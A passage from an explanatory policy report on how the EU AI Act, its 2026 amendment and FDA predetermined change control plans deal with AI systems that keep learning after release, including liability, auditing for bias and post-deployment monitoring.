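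These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved that date to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit. It moved the date to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment cites delays in the technical standards that companies need to show compliance.

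Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a lender released a model in November 2027 and retrained it every month, Article 15 would apply only if the retraining counted as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

The amendment also makes it easier to audit whether an ethnic group is disappearing from the records. An auditor needs to know who belongs to the group, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Providers of high-risk systems already had limited permission to use it to detect bias. The amendment extends that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

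### Change plans approved in advance

A manufacturer of medical software normally needs new authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's final December 2024 guidance for AI devices describes three parts of a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need their own review.

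Such a plan controls a feedback loop only if it specifies the right test. Suppose a plan let the hospital alarm retrain every year as long as its predictions matched the latest death rates. After a year in which the alarm prevented deaths, the retrained model would pass this test, and the alarm would no longer sound for patients who need it. A better plan would require an estimate of the risk without treatment, or evidence that patients do at least as well under the new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work on medical devices that calls for monitoring after approval and standardised tests while learning continues.

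### Rules written for finished models

In the December 2025 Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend argues that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. Some rules in the AI Act and in California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If a model gains new abilities while in use, the computing power used to train it and any audit done before release become poorer guides to what it can do.

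Continual learning also complicates liability. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care that its model does not discriminate, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able to detect or prevent it. Rules about the developer's conduct would not catch the change either, because it happened after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* similarly warns that a safe model could lose its safety training by accident or through data from malicious users, and suggests monitoring after deployment.

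Existing law already answers part of this argument. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies specifically to systems that keep learning. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and a recital reproduced in the AI Act Explorer cites the risks of continued learning as one reason. Under Article 43(4), a change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and it was part of the original assessment. The FDA's change plans are similar, so neither set of rules depends on a model staying fixed.

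This reply works best for a narrow-purpose system whose provider controls the retraining, such as a credit model. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately from each user, because nobody can list in advance what millions of copies will learn. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that such learning may never arrive or may prove harmless. Regulators could monitor every copy, but they would have to examine what each user had taught it, which would considerably reduce users' privacy.
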